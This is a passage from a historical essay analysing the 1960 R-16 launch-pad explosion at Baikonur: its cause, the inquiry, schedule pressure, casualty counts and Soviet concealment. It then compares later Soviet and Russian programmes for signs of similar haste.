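In RussianSpaceWeb's reconstruction, the men in the command bunker noticed the wrong position only after the batteries on both stages were live. One of the site's sources says the batteries were activated early because of worries about how they would work in the cold. In this account an operator was correcting an oversight under time pressure, whereas in Boltenko's the senior men had unknowingly scheduled the steps that caused the accident. In either case, somebody needed to check the new order of steps against the wiring. By one account, an engineer had the only copy of a rough diagram of the electrical system but could not get permission to enter the pad.

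The commission had gathered at a ground station 800 metres from the missile, where workers had built a wooden terrace for watching the launch. When the managers announced another half-hour delay, Nedelin had himself driven to the pad to find out what was going on, and his subordinates followed. Gerchik had someone fetch a chair for Nedelin, who sat 15 to 20 metres from the missile.

Khrushchev's son Sergei quotes a witness in the bunker who heard someone ask whether to move the distributor to zero, and someone else tell him to go ahead. As the distributor turned back, it sent a command to the valve that controlled ignition of the second-stage engine. The designers had included this command as a backup in case the main system failed to start the engine in flight. Because the batteries were supplying power and only that valve held back the propellants, the engine started at 18:45, about half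 an hour before the rescheduled launch. It burned through the tanks of the first stage below, and more than 120 tonnes of propellant caught fire. The fireball grew to as much as 120 metres across.

### What the inquiry found

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, then the head of state, to the range with a team of investigators, who landed the next morning. They concluded that the direct cause was a design flaw in the control system, which allowed the ignition valve to operate during launch preparations. None of the earlier tests had revealed the flaw. They added that the crew could have avoided the fire by resetting the distributor before switching on the onboard power. They also criticised the managers for being too confident that such a complex missile was safe, and for making decisions without proper analysis.

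The technical finding is convincing because it fits the sequence of events in the other accounts, and Siddiqi identifies the missing safeguard, a circuit to block stray commands to the second stage. NOVA instead attributes the signal to a bad wiring connection. There had been a wiring fault the day before, but it was in the first stage, and a distributor that worked as built could have started the engine without a wiring fault.

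The inquiry was less independent on the question of haste. Two of its members, Dmitry Ustinov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission, and Konstantin Rudnev, who chaired the State Committee for Defence Technology, had helped to run the system that produced the timetable. Rudnev's deputy had also been one of Nedelin's deputies on the R-16 commission. In the passages that RussianSpaceWeb quotes, the investigators mention neither the anniversary nor any pressure from Moscow. They did name the control system, whose chief designer, Konoplev, had died at the pad. They also wanted test launches to resume in November 1960, so the explosion had not persuaded them that the programme should slow down.

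Siddiqi describes a commission headed by Yangel that formed immediately after the accident. This may have been a separate technical group, since Russian editors later published a preliminary technical report from 25 October. If so, Yangel, who designed the missile, was the first person to investigate the accident.

### The evidence of schedule pressure

The CIA's *Various Aspects of Soviet Ballistic Missile Development* (1961), a field report based on information up to July 1961, is an early source for the claim that a deadline caused the disaster. The informant said that the managers had wanted a success as a "gift" for the anniversary, and that the disaster happened because specialists "were under pressure and tried to hurry". The agency had not evaluated the report, and the informant made a large error in thinking that the missile had a new nuclear engine. But he correctly reported that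 the second stage ignited too early and set off the first. His account shows that people with access to the Soviet missile programme were blaming haste within nine months of the explosion, decades before the survivors published their memoirs.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), Boris Chertok, an engineer in Korolev's bureau, wrote in his history *Rockets and People* that the R-16 had been ahead of schedule, with a first launch planned for July 1961, until Nedelin decided to launch by 7 November 1960. If he was right, Nedelin cut about eight months from the test programme. Korolev was Yangel's main competitor, however, so Chertok was not a neutral observer of how the R-16 was managed.

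His claim depends partly on when the State Commission was set up, which two participants remembered differently. Gerchik dated the government decree to 22 February 1960, while A. Matrenin, another general at the range, put it in September. The R-7's test commission had begun work nine months before that missile's first flight, so a February decree would fit an autumn launch that officials had planned well ahead, and would fit poorly with a target of July 1961. A September decree, in the same month that the missile arrived, would look much more like a sudden change of plan. Gerchik cites the decree by number, which counts somewhat in favour of February.

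There is better evidence of pressure on the last day. Eyewitnesses said that Nedelin received at least two calls from the Kremlin on 24 October, possibly from Khrushchev himself, asking when the missile would fly. None reported an order to launch regardless of the risk. But Nedelin had been reporting to Khrushchev every day, and two such calls within hours probably put as much pressure on him as an order would have. Crews at the pad were short of time, so they were running tests and launch preparations simultaneously.

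Minutes before the explosion, some engineers still wanted to wait. General Aleksandr Mrykin invited Yangel to take a cigarette break, and Andronik Iosifyan, a leading specialist in electrical systems, went with them. Iosifyan persuaded a colleague, Bogomolov, who did not smoke, to come too. According to Chertok's memoirs, Iosifyan and Bogomolov hoped to talk Yangel into postponing the launch again. They may have thought a private conversation would work better than a formal objection in front of Nedelin. The break saved all four men's lives. Iosifyan and Bogomolov's plan is good evidence that experienced people doubted the missile was ready.

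The R-16 therefore meets all three criteria for a rushed programme. The managers tied the launch to a political anniversary, ran preparations in parallel, and accepted a leak and a control system that had already misfired. Chertok's date of July 1961 would strengthen this conclusion, but the conclusion does not depend on it.

### Nedelin at the pad

Smithsonian magazine calls Nedelin the man who caused the disaster. As commander of the missile forces, he outranked everyone who might have ordered him off the pad. When someone suggested that he leave, he reportedly replied, "What's there to be afraid of? Am I not an officer?" His closest associates later defended his decision to stay as a sign of his dedication, but other veterans thought he had only distracted the crew and made the pad less safe.

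At least one man died because Nedelin was there. Yevgeny Ostashev, who ran the directorate that tested Korolev's R-7, had no work to do on the R-16 and had come to get Nedelin's signature on papers for a new R-7 launch site. Normal rules would have kept both men away from a fuelled missile, but Nedelin was sitting in a chair near it.

The casualty list suggests that Marshal Nedelin's entourage made up a small part of the dead. Of the 57 members of the armed forces it names, 40 were lieutenants, sergeants or ordinary soldiers, and most of these were probably working on the missile or its equipment. They were there because the commission had decided to repair and prepare the missile while it was fuelled. Nedelin's presence mattered more for its effect on discipline. The range officers did not feel able to overrule him, so crew members who had finished their tasks could stay as well.

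In 1965 CIA analysts suggested instead that the toll was high because the missile exploded as people were leaving the control bunkers. Aerial photographs showed that they had to pass the launch pad to get back to their base, and the 1961 informant had described Nedelin coming out of a shelter after a failed launch. But according to survivors, the crowd was already around the missile when the engine started.

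### What would have happened without the deadline

The design flaw would have been there even without the rush. Soviet missile electronics were generally weak, and the same CIA informant said that control systems were still unreliable, parts were faulty and the industry lacked trained specialists. More time might have helped the engineers find the flaw, for instance by resetting the distributor with live batteries on an empty missile, where an opening valve would have done no harm. But they might not have thought of that test. The next R-16 flew in February 1961, after the inquiry and further work on the control system, and failed in flight when the second stage lost yaw control.

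The decision to repair the missile with full tanks is much harder to explain without the anniversary deadline. The factory was building as many as five more missiles, so losing one for a month or two would have delayed the programme without endangering it. Without the deadline, the managers could have drained the first missile, however awkwardly, and returned it to the factory, giving engineers weeks to rebuild the panel and check the order of operations. If Boltenko is right that the late reset was a response to the panel's failure, the sequence that started the engine would probably not have happened.

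The 7 November anniversary probably made the managers less willing to lose a month in October 1960, but it was only one source of the pressure on them, and they might have faced another deadline without it. Khrushchev wanted the missile for strategic reasons, and he had told the world that his factories were mass-producing such weapons. Even after losing its first missile, a launch pad and many of its specialists, the programme flew an R-16 five months before the date that Chertok gives as the original target. Either that target was generous or the rush continued after the anniversary.

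The death toll depended less on the date, because Nedelin and Yangel had already stayed by the missile during fuelling, before the failures of 23 October put the launch in doubt. Nedelin's remark about being an officer also sounds more like bravado than haste. If only the people needed for the last steps had been at the pad, the same fault would still have destroyed the missile but killed far fewer people. A less hurried programme under Nedelin might have had fewer people there, since fewer crews would have been working at once, but it would probably still have had some.

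### How many people died

Early reports put the death toll as high as 300. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, gave that figure, and the Guardian repeated it in 1965. In December 1960, an Italian news agency had reported 100 deaths. Another CIA informant said that an aircraft factory had received an order for 60 or 70 aluminium coffins, supposedly for the victims, a number closer to the official list of the dead than Penkovsky's.

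The firmest figures come from a casualty list that, according to RussianSpaceWeb, Major General G. Efimenko signed on 27 and 28 October while standing in for the injured Gerchik. It records 74 dead, 57 of them military and 17 civilian, and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured later died, and searchers found the bodies of two more soldiers outside the site's perimeter after Efimenko had submitted the list, bringing the toll to 92. The list went to Brezhnev and stayed in a secret Central Committee archive until Boris Yeltsin's administration released it in the 1990s.

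*День, когда не стартуют ракеты на Байконуре* ("The day when rockets do not launch at Baikonur"), a 2024 anniversary article by the Russian Emergencies Ministry, gives the official toll as 78. That is only four more than the 74 on the list, so it may include a few people who died of their injuries in the first days. It is probably too low, because it cannot include all sixteen people who died later.

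Chertok put the death toll at 126. Siddiqi adopted his figure in the NASA history but noted that reports ranged from 92 to 165. Boltenko gives the official count as 57 military and 17 civilian deaths, and adds that other sources report 126. If Chertok is right, the official records omit at least 34 people. This is possible, because the list covers people whom officials had identified by 28 October, and the fire reduced some bodies to ash. But commanders would have noticed who failed to return to their units.

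The burial figures do not settle the death toll. RussianSpaceWeb reports that 84 soldiers and officers were buried in the mass grave at the range, which is more than the 74 military deaths in its own total. Boltenko says 54, which fits the official list, since a few families buried their dead elsewhere and Nedelin's ashes went into the Kremlin wall. The dead and injured on the list add up to 123, which is close to 126, so someone may once have counted all the casualties as deaths, but nothing in the published record confirms this guess. The count of 92 has the best support, because it starts from a list of names and each later addition has an explanation.

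## What the Soviet Union concealed and what it repaired

On the night of the explosion, while searchers were still looking for Nedelin, a coded message with Yangel's signature went to the Kremlin. It reported that a fire had destroyed the missile's tanks and that casualties might number 100 or more, with several dozen dead. Soviet leaders therefore already had a fairly accurate account when the state news agency TASS announced the next day that Nedelin had died in an air crash. Drexel and Kelley's argument about censorship depends more on what weapons designers and testers knew.

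### The air crash

On 26 October the newspapers printed a short communiqué from the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers that named no victim except Nedelin. His funeral took place in Red Square the next day. According to RussianSpaceWeb, officials advised relatives of the other victims to say that those victims too had died in a plane crash. Boltenko adds that bereaved families could choose any Soviet city to live in and received a flat there and a good pension, and that the injured could choose their next job or posting. These benefits gave the families a reason to keep quiet, though they may have been offered only out of generosity.

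Secrecy did some harm that same night. When the first survivors reached the local hospital, officials refused to tell the doctors which "secret" chemical had poisoned the patients until the doctors had asked several times. There is no evidence that the delay killed any of the sixteen who later died.

The air crash story lasted about six weeks abroad. On 8 December the Italian agency Continentale reported that Nedelin had died with 100 other leading soldiers and scientists in a "catastrophic explosion" at an unidentified missile site, and the New York Times picked up the report. American intelligence already had reason to doubt the story, because it had no evidence of any aircraft crash in the Soviet Union on 24 October. The Space Review reports that an American intelligence source, probably a network of seismic or low-frequency sound sensors, had detected a possible explosion near the Aral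 Sea that day. Flights between the test range and Dnepropetrovsk, where Yangel's factory stood, then reached the highest level the CIA had ever seen. An American satellite photographed the range a few weeks later. *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*, by the American space writer James Oberg (1990), quotes an intelligence officer who remembered the scorched area as "tremendous".

The CIA wrote up the case only in October 1965, almost certainly because the Guardian had just published Penkovsky's version, in which a nuclear-powered missile blew up. The Guardian had also written that scientists were rushing to test the weapon in time for the anniversary of the Revolution, according to the Washington Post's *Soviet Secret Weapon Killed 300 in '60 Blast* (1965). The CIA's analysts dismissed the nuclear engine and tried to identify the missile by elimination. They reasoned that the R-7 was too reliable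 to explain the traffic to Dnepropetrovsk, and that the Soviets could have fixed a faulty launch pad in less than the four months that passed before a new missile flew. A footnote correctly named the missile as the first SS-7, the Western designation for the R-16. The analysts were less sure in the main text, where they wrote that if some other missile had exploded, its makers had still not corrected the fault.

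A few months earlier, *Ogonyok* had printed a photograph of an R-16 launch on its back cover. It was the first picture of the missile in any Soviet publication, according to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*, and the CIA used it to work out the missile's dimensions. Five years after the accident, the authorities were evidently willing to show off the missile, but they denied the accident for another 24 years.

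People without access to secret files misidentified the rocket. In a 1981 book Oberg argued that it had been bound for Mars, because two Mars probes had failed at launch earlier that October, the Soviets usually prepared three vehicles for a major mission, and the launch window for Mars was closing. His theory did not explain why the ships that tracked the Mars probes had turned for home before the explosion, or how the pad used for the probes could launch another rocket only five weeks after it. He was losing faith in the idea by 1988, and *Ogonyok* settled the question in 1989 with an account by Aleksandr Bolotin, a young officer at the range, who wrote that the rocket was an intercontinental missile.

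The magazine reported the event more reliably than its cause. In Oberg's summary, a technician had probably plugged a first-stage cable into a second-stage socket. According to the Los Angeles Times, the article said that workers were still installing an electrical distributor, which somehow gave the command to ignite. The inquiry's finding stayed in closed files until the 1990s. In April 1990 Soviet television showed what appeared to be film of the explosion without identifying it.

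### What the inquiry changed

The investigators had good evidence. General Matrenin had shouted to his men in the control bunker not to touch the main panel, so that the switches would stay as they were when the engine started. According to Sergei Khrushchev, his father warned the investigators against rushing to judgment.

They recommended further tests of the flight control system, a review of the order of launch preparations and better safety measures. The first two addressed problems they had found. But they also wanted the damaged pad repaired and a second one finished within 10 to 15 days, so that testing could resume in November. That would have left at most five weeks to test and correct the control system.

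The programme took more time over the second missile. With Yangel in hospital, his bureau put a leading engineer, Vitaly Chekhovsky, in charge of preparing the next missiles. Vladimir Sergeev, a department head at another control-system institute, took over Konoplev's bureau in Kharkiv and led the upgrades to the R-16's controls. The second missile reached the range on 1 January 1961, work on it began on 4 January, and it flew on 2 February. It spent about as long at the range as the first missile had, and the extra time came before delivery, while the engineers were changing the control system. The second missile also spent longer on the pad, standing there for six days through several delays, whereas the managers had allowed about two days for the first.

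Brezhnev told the staff at the range that the commission did not mean to punish anyone, because the guilty "had been punished already". According to a claim that goes back to Chertok's memoirs, officials nevertheless held a man named I. A. Doroshenko accountable, but what happened to him is unclear. An amnesty makes engineers more likely to admit mistakes, because nobody will go to prison for them. Nedelin was dead, but this amnesty also protected other senior people, sparing Ustinov and Rudnev awkward questions about the timetable.

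General Andrei Sokolov, who ran the Defence Ministry's main missile research institute, replaced Nedelin as chairman of the State Commission. According to RussianSpaceWeb, he made individuals strictly responsible for technical problems during processing and had every operation in the assembly building documented. Such records might have shown in October that the current distributor was still in its post-launch position. Making individuals responsible also gives them a reason to hide faults for fear of blame, although full records make that harder.

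Sokolov had himself been a member of Nedelin's commission, which had agreed to repair the fuelled missile. His rules, as RussianSpaceWeb describes them, also covered the assembly building, but the worst decisions of October were made at the pad. The number of lives at risk depended more on whether he cleared the pad of spectators. The Space Review compares an American accident in December 1960, when a Titan I missile blew up while a crew was lowering it into its silo in California. Nobody was hurt, because the US Air Force limited who could be near a fuelled rocket.

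### Twenty-two flights

RussianSpaceWeb's launch log for 1961, which lists 22 flights from the Tyuratam range, is the best evidence of whether the repairs worked. In the table, "long" means beyond the target and "short" means before it.

| No. | Date (1961) | Normal? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 February | No | Second stage lost yaw control at 165 seconds |
| 2 | 3 March | No | Lost stability after the stages separated |
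| 3 | 15 April | No | Second stage cut off early; fell 123 km short |
| 4 | 21 April | No | Out of control at 85 seconds; destroyed automatically |
| 5 | 16 May | Yes, roughly | 5.5 km long, 6.6 km to the right |
| 6 | 24 May | No | A first-stage engine gave no thrust; fell 8–10 km from the pad |
| 7 | 2 June | Yes | 3.5 km long, 9.4 km to the right |
| 8 | 6 June | No | Second-stage steering engine gave no thrust |
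| 9 | 16 June | No | A first-stage engine gave no thrust; fell 500 m from a pad |
| 10 | 22 July | No | Control system cut off the second stage early |
| 11 | 9 August | No | Control fault; 76 km to the right |
| 12 | 13 August | No | Control fault; 53 km to the right |
| 13 | 4 September | Yes | 0.9 km long, almost no sideways error |
| 14 | 10 September | Yes | 0.6 km long, 0.7 km to the side |
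| 15 | 13 September | Yes | First flight to a Pacific target |
| 16 | 17 September | Yes | Pacific target |
| 17 | 22 September | No | Second-stage engine failed |
| 18 | 9 October | Yes | Far East target |
| 19 | 11 October | No | First-stage engine trouble |
| 20 | 15 October | Yes | Slightly short, Pacific target |
| 21 | 22 October | Yes | Pacific target |
| 22 | 28 October | Yes | Slightly short, Pacific target |

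Two of the first twelve flights went normally, compared with eight of the last ten. Even in those two early flights, the missiles landed more than 8 kilometres from their targets. The first two missiles launched in September missed by less than a kilometre.

Some accounts, including Boltenko's, call the flight of 2 February a success, perhaps because the missile at least left the pad, unlike in October. But according to the log, it crashed north of Tomsk, and the CIA's 1965 report, which drew on American monitoring, also recorded a failure that day. Oberg instead overstated the programme's failures. He wrote that the 1961 tests were unsuccessful, probably because so many experienced engineers had died, and that the resulting missile shortage drove Khrushchev to put rockets in Cuba in 1962. The R-16 was in service by then, although the number deployed may still have been small.

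No missile in the log started its second stage on the ground, so the fault that caused the disaster did not recur. The control system took longer to fix. Six of the ten failures in the first twelve flights were due to the control system or to a loss of stability that the log does not explain further. After the second August failure the managers waited 22 days before flying again, and none of the next ten flights failed for either reason. This is what one would expect on the favourable reading of Soviet testing.

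The engine failures fit that reading less well. First-stage engines failed on 24 May and 16 June and had trouble again on 11 October, though the log does not record whether the cause was the same each time. Some gaps between flights were also short. On 13 August the managers launched a missile four days after another had veered 76 kilometres off course, and the new one veered 53 kilometres. Four days is very little time to diagnose and fix a control fault. They may have wanted a second set of measurements, which would be a legitimate but expensive reason to fly.

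The government accepted the R-16 into service on 20 October 1961, before finishing the trials that were supposed to inform that decision. The missile had flown 20 times, eight of them normally, and had last failed nine days earlier. The two remaining test flights both went well, but nobody could have known that when the missile was accepted. The first R-16 units went on duty on 1 November, six days before that year's anniversary of the Revolution, though no source connects the two dates. Six of the last eight flights before acceptance had been normal, so the decision was at least defensible. It looks mildly rushed, but far less reckless than the launch preparations a year earlier.

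The missile's makers must have understood the limits of the version the forces received. It could stay fuelled for only a few days, so crews kept it in a hangar and had to roll it out, raise it and fuel it in the open, where an enemy could hit it. Yangel's bureau was already working on a silo version. A steering engine failed on its first flight from a silo in June 1962, and problems persisted through several more flights before the engineers solved them. The first unit with silo missiles went on duty in February 1963.

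### The silo fire of 1963

On 24 October 1963, exactly three years after the R-16 explosion, a fire broke out at the same range in a silo holding an R-9A, an intercontinental missile from Korolev's bureau. It killed seven servicemen and a civilian specialist. Boltenko, who began his service at that silo the following year, writes that the fire followed comprehensive tests of the missile and was caused by a high concentration of oxygen. Many materials that are safe in ordinary air burn fiercely in oxygen, so a small spark in an enclosed shaft can start such a fire.

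The R-9A was the R-16's rival. Korolev favoured very cold propellants such as liquid oxygen over Yangel's storable ones. Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* describes how this dispute lost Korolev his standing with Khrushchev and split him from the engine designer Valentin Glushko. In 1959 Ustinov sided with Glushko, and Korolev had to keep using an engine that had given trouble.

The R-9A fire and the R-16 explosion had different physical causes, although both happened on the same day of the year and killed people beside a missile. Oxygen was a hazard of Korolev's propellants, not Yangel's, and a circuit that blocked stray commands would not have protected against it. Any closer resemblance would be in how the work was managed. In 1960 the crew had to check the membranes by ear. If the 1963 crew could not measure the oxygen, or had a warning and carried on, the lesson of 1960 had not been learned.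 Boltenko does not say whether either was the case, and he gives no hint of a deadline. The eight deaths might mean that only a normal working crew was present, whereas about 250 people were around the R-16. This evidence does not show that the R-9A was a rushed programme or that the fire repeated the earlier disaster.

Baikonur has since stopped launching on 24 October. Staff and families gather at the graves instead.

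### What other design bureaus could have known

None of the accounts describes another bureau making a mistake because it had been denied the facts about the R-16. The claim that secrecy caused such mistakes is an inference, and there is considerable reason to doubt it.

News of the accident could hardly have stayed inside Yangel's bureau. Glushko, who supplied the main engines for both the R-16 and the R-9A, sat on the R-16 commission. The commission also had two members from the bureau that designed nuclear warheads and others from the committees for shipbuilding and radio electronics. The 17 civilians on the casualty list worked for seven organisations in five cities. The R-7's testers lost their chief, Ostashev. Sergeev, the new head of the Kharkiv bureau, had come from an institute elsewhere in the industry, so he brought outside experience to the repair and could share its lessons with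 former colleagues.

Everyone at the range seems to have known about the explosion. Soon after Boltenko arrived in 1964, a former classmate told him the story and warned him not to repeat it. The town had a memorial with 54 name plaques, which newlyweds visited on their wedding day. The range's museum displayed a scorched notebook found on an engineer's body, and Oberg writes that it had no label because the workers did not need one.

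Knowing why a missile had burned was more useful than knowing only that it had. People could learn from colleagues' stories to keep away from a fuelled rocket. A designer in another city was much less likely to learn from them that resetting a distributor with live batteries could open an ignition valve, or that a crew needed a tested way to drain a missile before an emergency. To learn this, he would have had to see the inquiry's conclusions or talk to somebody who had. The chief designers could probably get the conclusions, but it is much less certain that the engineers who drew the circuits could, and they needed the details most.

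The relevant records are incomplete. In 1990 a museum official at the cosmodrome told Oberg that if Oberg knew of all the explosions and deaths, he would be horrified at the extent of the deception. Oberg gathered that superiors had regularly ordered the museum's staff to destroy records.

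## Whether haste recurred in other programmes

The R-16 programme meets all three criteria for a rushed programme, but Marshal Nedelin may have been an unusually reckless chairman, and the anniversary may have been an unusual temptation to hurry. Other programmes can show whether the same habits appeared without such a chairman or anniversary. Each case needs evidence from before the accident about dates, trials and known faults.

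### The submarine K-19

K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear-powered submarine to carry ballistic missiles. Shipbuilders at Severodvinsk laid her down on 17 October 1958, and the navy commissioned her on 12 November 1960. The Soviet leadership wanted an answer to the American Polaris submarines, the first of which, the USS George Washington, entered service at the end of 1959. Accidents during construction killed about ten workers.

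K-19 took 25 months to build, and the American missile submarine George Washington took 26. The Americans had saved time by lengthening an attack submarine already on the slipway to make room for the missiles. Building speed alone is therefore weak evidence of haste on K-19. The faults found during her sea trials are better evidence. On a deep dive, water entered the reactor compartment because workers had left out a gasket. After a run at full power, the crew found that most of the rubber coating had come off the hull. The trials were long, covering some 17,000 kilometres, and the yard repaired the faults they exposed. But in December 1960, a month after commissioning, a pump in a reactor's cooling circuit failed, and specialists had to repair it at sea.

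On 4 July 1961, during an exercise in the North Atlantic, one of the submarine K-19's two reactors lost its coolant. The designers had not included a backup cooling system. The captain, Nikolai Zateyev, ordered his engineers to weld together a makeshift one, and they worked beside the reactor in radioactive steam. The repair held, but eight of the men died within weeks. The authorities swore the crew to secrecy, and Zateyev could tell the story only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

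Officials traced the leak to the shipyard, where a drop of molten metal from a welder's electrode had fallen on an unprotected pipe and started a crack. Nikolai Mormul, a retired rear admiral, said instead that workers first ran the reactor ashore without a pressure gauge on the cooling circuit and put the pipes under twice the permitted pressure. Both explanations involve careless work, which is more common in a hurried yard, but neither involves a deadline. The designers chose to leave out a backup system, and longer trials would not have changed that.

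The evidence of haste in the K-19 programme is weaker than the submarine's reputation suggests. K-19 probably meets the first criterion, since the race with Polaris drove the timetable, though there was no equivalent of the 7 November anniversary. It does not clearly meet the second. On the third, the navy sent a boat with a bad record on a long exercise, but had repaired the faults it knew about.

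### Soyuz 1 and the N1

The bureau that built the R-7 and R-9A missiles also built the Soyuz spacecraft and the N1 Moon rocket. These were not weapons, but the same industry and many of the same officers ran their trials.

All three uncrewed Soyuz missions before the first crewed flight went wrong. In November 1966, controllers could not steer the first, Kosmos 133, properly in orbit, and it never landed. On 14 December, the launch of the second stopped when a booster failed to ignite, and the escape system then fired unexpectedly while crews were working on the rocket. The third, Kosmos 140, came down in the Aral Sea in February 1967. Ten weeks later, on 23 April, Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1. The Soviet leadership was pressing for a spectacular mission in which two crewed craft would dock and exchange passengers. A solar panel failed to open in orbit, and the next day the parachutes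 failed and Komarov died. Thunderstorms had forced managers to cancel the launch of the other craft, which probably saved its three cosmonauts from dying the same way.

Soyuz 1 is the clearest case of haste after the R-16. Three uncrewed flights had failed, and the managers should have waited for a clean one before risking a pilot. They knew the craft had faults, although the earlier flights had not exposed the parachute defect that killed Komarov. Historians doubt the popular story that engineers listed 203 faults in a memorandum that never reached the leadership, which rests largely on what one former KGB officer recalled decades later. The three failed flights are sufficient evidence of haste without it. Afterwards the programme went back to uncrewed flights, and the next cosmonaut to fly a Soyuz launched in October 1968, eighteen months later.

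The N1 programme never test-fired the rocket's complete 30-engine first stage on the ground, because it did not build a large enough test stand. Leonid Voskresensky, Korolev's deputy for testing, argued for one and lost. Engineers also could not fire each engine before installing it. The NK-15 engine had explosively operated valves that could not close again after use, so the makers fired samples from each batch and installed the others untested.

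All four N1 rockets failed, between February 1969 and November 1972. The second fell back and wrecked its pad on 3 July 1969, thirteen days before Apollo 11 launched. The engines caused the first two failures, and firing the whole stage on the ground could well have revealed the problem. Such a test might not have prevented the third failure, when the rocket rolled out of control because of how its exhaust interacted with the surrounding air in flight.

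The N1 almost certainly meets the second criterion. It also meets the first, because a 1964 decree called for a Moon landing in 1967 or 1968, although that date had to move. Combining test steps is not always reckless. NASA flew the first Saturn V with all three stages live, instead of adding them one at a time as more cautious engineers would have done, but it had fired those stages on the ground first. The N1's builders eventually commissioned a replacement engine, the NK-33, which crews could test and then fly, but the government cancelled the rocket before it flew with the new engines.

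### Plesetsk, 1980

On 18 March 1980 a Vostok-2M rocket exploded at Plesetsk, the northern launch site, while a crew was fuelling it to launch a military satellite. Forty-four people died in the fire, four more died in hospital, and 87 others were injured. It is the deadliest Soviet launch accident on record after the R-16 explosion, which at first glance it resembles.

But the Vostok-2M explosion meets none of the criteria for haste. The rocket was an established design that had been flying for 16 years, and this would have been about its seventieth launch. The preliminary tests had gone as expected. Crews had been busy, launching five other rockets from the same pad since 30 January, but that was ordinary work at a site that launched satellites all year. The accounts mention no anniversary or visiting marshal, and the explosion came more than two hours before the planned launch, when nobody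 was yet short of time.

The first commission blamed the launch crew. In July 1981 another crew narrowly escaped a similar accident, and engineers then found the cause in filters for hydrogen peroxide, which the rocket used to drive its pumps. The supplier had switched to the wrong solder when making the filters. It contained lead, which makes concentrated peroxide break down violently, and nobody had recognised the danger.

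The March 1980 accident did not coincide with a political date. If it had, writers would surely have blamed the date, and they would have been wrong. The accident is relevant to secrecy and blame, because a commission that finds fault with dead soldiers has little reason to take a filter apart, and so for sixteen months crews kept fuelling rockets that might have carried the same part. It also showed that, two decades after the R-16 explosion, at least 135 people could still be within reach of a rocket during fuelling, though most of them, unlike Nedelin's entourage, had work to do there.

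### The Bulava

The Russian navy needed a new submarine missile in the 1990s, and its first candidate, the Bark, failed in all three test launches. In 1998 the government replaced it with the Bulava and moved the work from the Makeyev bureau, which had designed nearly all Soviet submarine missiles, to the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology under Yuri Solomonov. The institute had built the land-based Topol-M but had never built a sea-based missile.

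Soviet designers usually tested a submarine missile in three steps. They ejected it from a submerged stand to check the underwater launch, then flew it from a stand on land, and only then launched it from a submarine. To save time and money, the Bulava's developers largely skipped the stands and tested from a converted submarine, the Dmitri Donskoi. They had experience from the Topol-M to draw on. But engineers have less to examine when a missile fails after an underwater launch than when it fails after leaving a pad, and each attempt requires a submarine.

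The Bulava missile's first two flights, in 2005, succeeded. Three failures in a row followed in late 2006, and another three between December 2008 and December 2009. In all, six of the eleven flights from 2005 to 2009 failed outright, and outside specialists thought that some of the official successes had been partial. The last failure produced a huge white spiral in the morning sky, which people across northern Norway photographed. The Defence Ministry said that the missile's third-stage engine had become unstable.

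Solomonov resigned as head of the institute in 2009 but stayed on as the missile's designer. He and officials blamed the failures on poor materials and weak quality control among several hundred suppliers, and insisted that the design was sound. Later events support this, though Solomonov had an interest in defending his design. In 2010 the defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, announced that factories would build three missiles as nearly identical as possible, so that engineers could tell a fault in the design from a fault in a single missile. The flights of October 2010 and all those of 2011 succeeded, without any announced redesign. The earlier failures had also begun in different parts of the missile, as one would expect if the cause was bad components. Test flights from a land stand would not have fixed the suppliers' quality control, but they might have revealed the problem before the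 missile was launched from a submarine.

The date was put back as the missile fell behind. The first submarine built for the Bulava, the Yuri Dolgoruky, joined the fleet in January 2013, years later than planned, and another test missile failed that September. Solomonov said in May 2024 that the president had just signed the decree accepting the Bulava into service, more than eleven years after the submarine joined the fleet. The Bulava therefore meets the second criterion, but there is little sign of the other two. The shortcut delayed the programme, and no test killed anybody.

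### The Burevestnik

Vladimir Putin presented the Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a small nuclear reactor for an engine, on 1 March 2018, seventeen days before a presidential election. He said it had flown successfully at the end of 2017, but American officials told reporters that Russia had launched the missile four times between November 2017 and February 2018 and that it had crashed each time. The longest flight, they said, had lasted about two minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that studies weapons of mass destruction, later counted at least 13 tests since 2016, with two partial successes.

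On 8 August 2019 an explosion on a platform in the White Sea, near the village of Nyonoksa, killed five specialists from Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov. The first official statement had mentioned two other deaths, so the toll may have been seven. Radiation rose briefly in the town of Severodvinsk. The state nuclear company, Rosatom, said that its staff had been working on an isotope power source for a liquid-fuelled engine. That October an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had caused the blast, and that the dead had been recovering a nuclear-powered missile left on the seabed after a failed test in early 2018.

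The American version explains the radiation and the presence of reactor specialists on a platform at sea. If it is right, the men died cleaning up after a failed test, and a deadline in 2019 may have played no part. Haste may have mattered earlier, if engineers launched four missiles in four months without time to learn why the previous one had crashed. That account relies on anonymous officials whose government had an interest in belittling the weapon. Hospital staff in Arkhangelsk later said that nobody had warned them the casualties were contaminated. In 1960, officials had similarly withheld the name of a poison from the doctors treating survivors of the R-16 explosion.

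Putin announced a successful test of the Burevestnik missile in October 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Sarmat Nuclear Missile Not Yet Deployed, Walking Back Past Claims* (2025). General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, said the missile had covered 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Norwegian intelligence confirmed a launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but no outside body has confirmed the distance. If the flight went as claimed, it came at least seven years after the programme's public debut, which looks more like patient and costly trial and error than a race to meet a deadline. There is too little evidence about test steps and known faults to settle whether the programme was rushed. The riskiest choice, flying an open reactor over the sea at all, was part of the missile's design.

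### The Sarmat

The Sarmat is a heavy intercontinental missile meant to replace the Soviet-era Voevoda. Yangel's old bureau designed the Voevoda in Dnepropetrovsk, now the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, so Russia could not use the same designers again. It gave the job to the Makeyev bureau, which had lost the submarine missile project in 1998. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment wrote in February 2026 that the designers essentially had to start from scratch, which led to errors, repeated work and constant delays.

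Officials nevertheless kept promising dates. The table sets what they said beside the missile's known flights up to that moment.

| When | What officials said about service | Successful flights | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | In service in 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| April 2021 | First regiment on duty by the end of 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2023 | On duty "in the near future" | 1 | 1 |
| September 2023 | Already on duty | 1 | 1 |
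| October 2025 | Not yet on duty | 1 | 2 |
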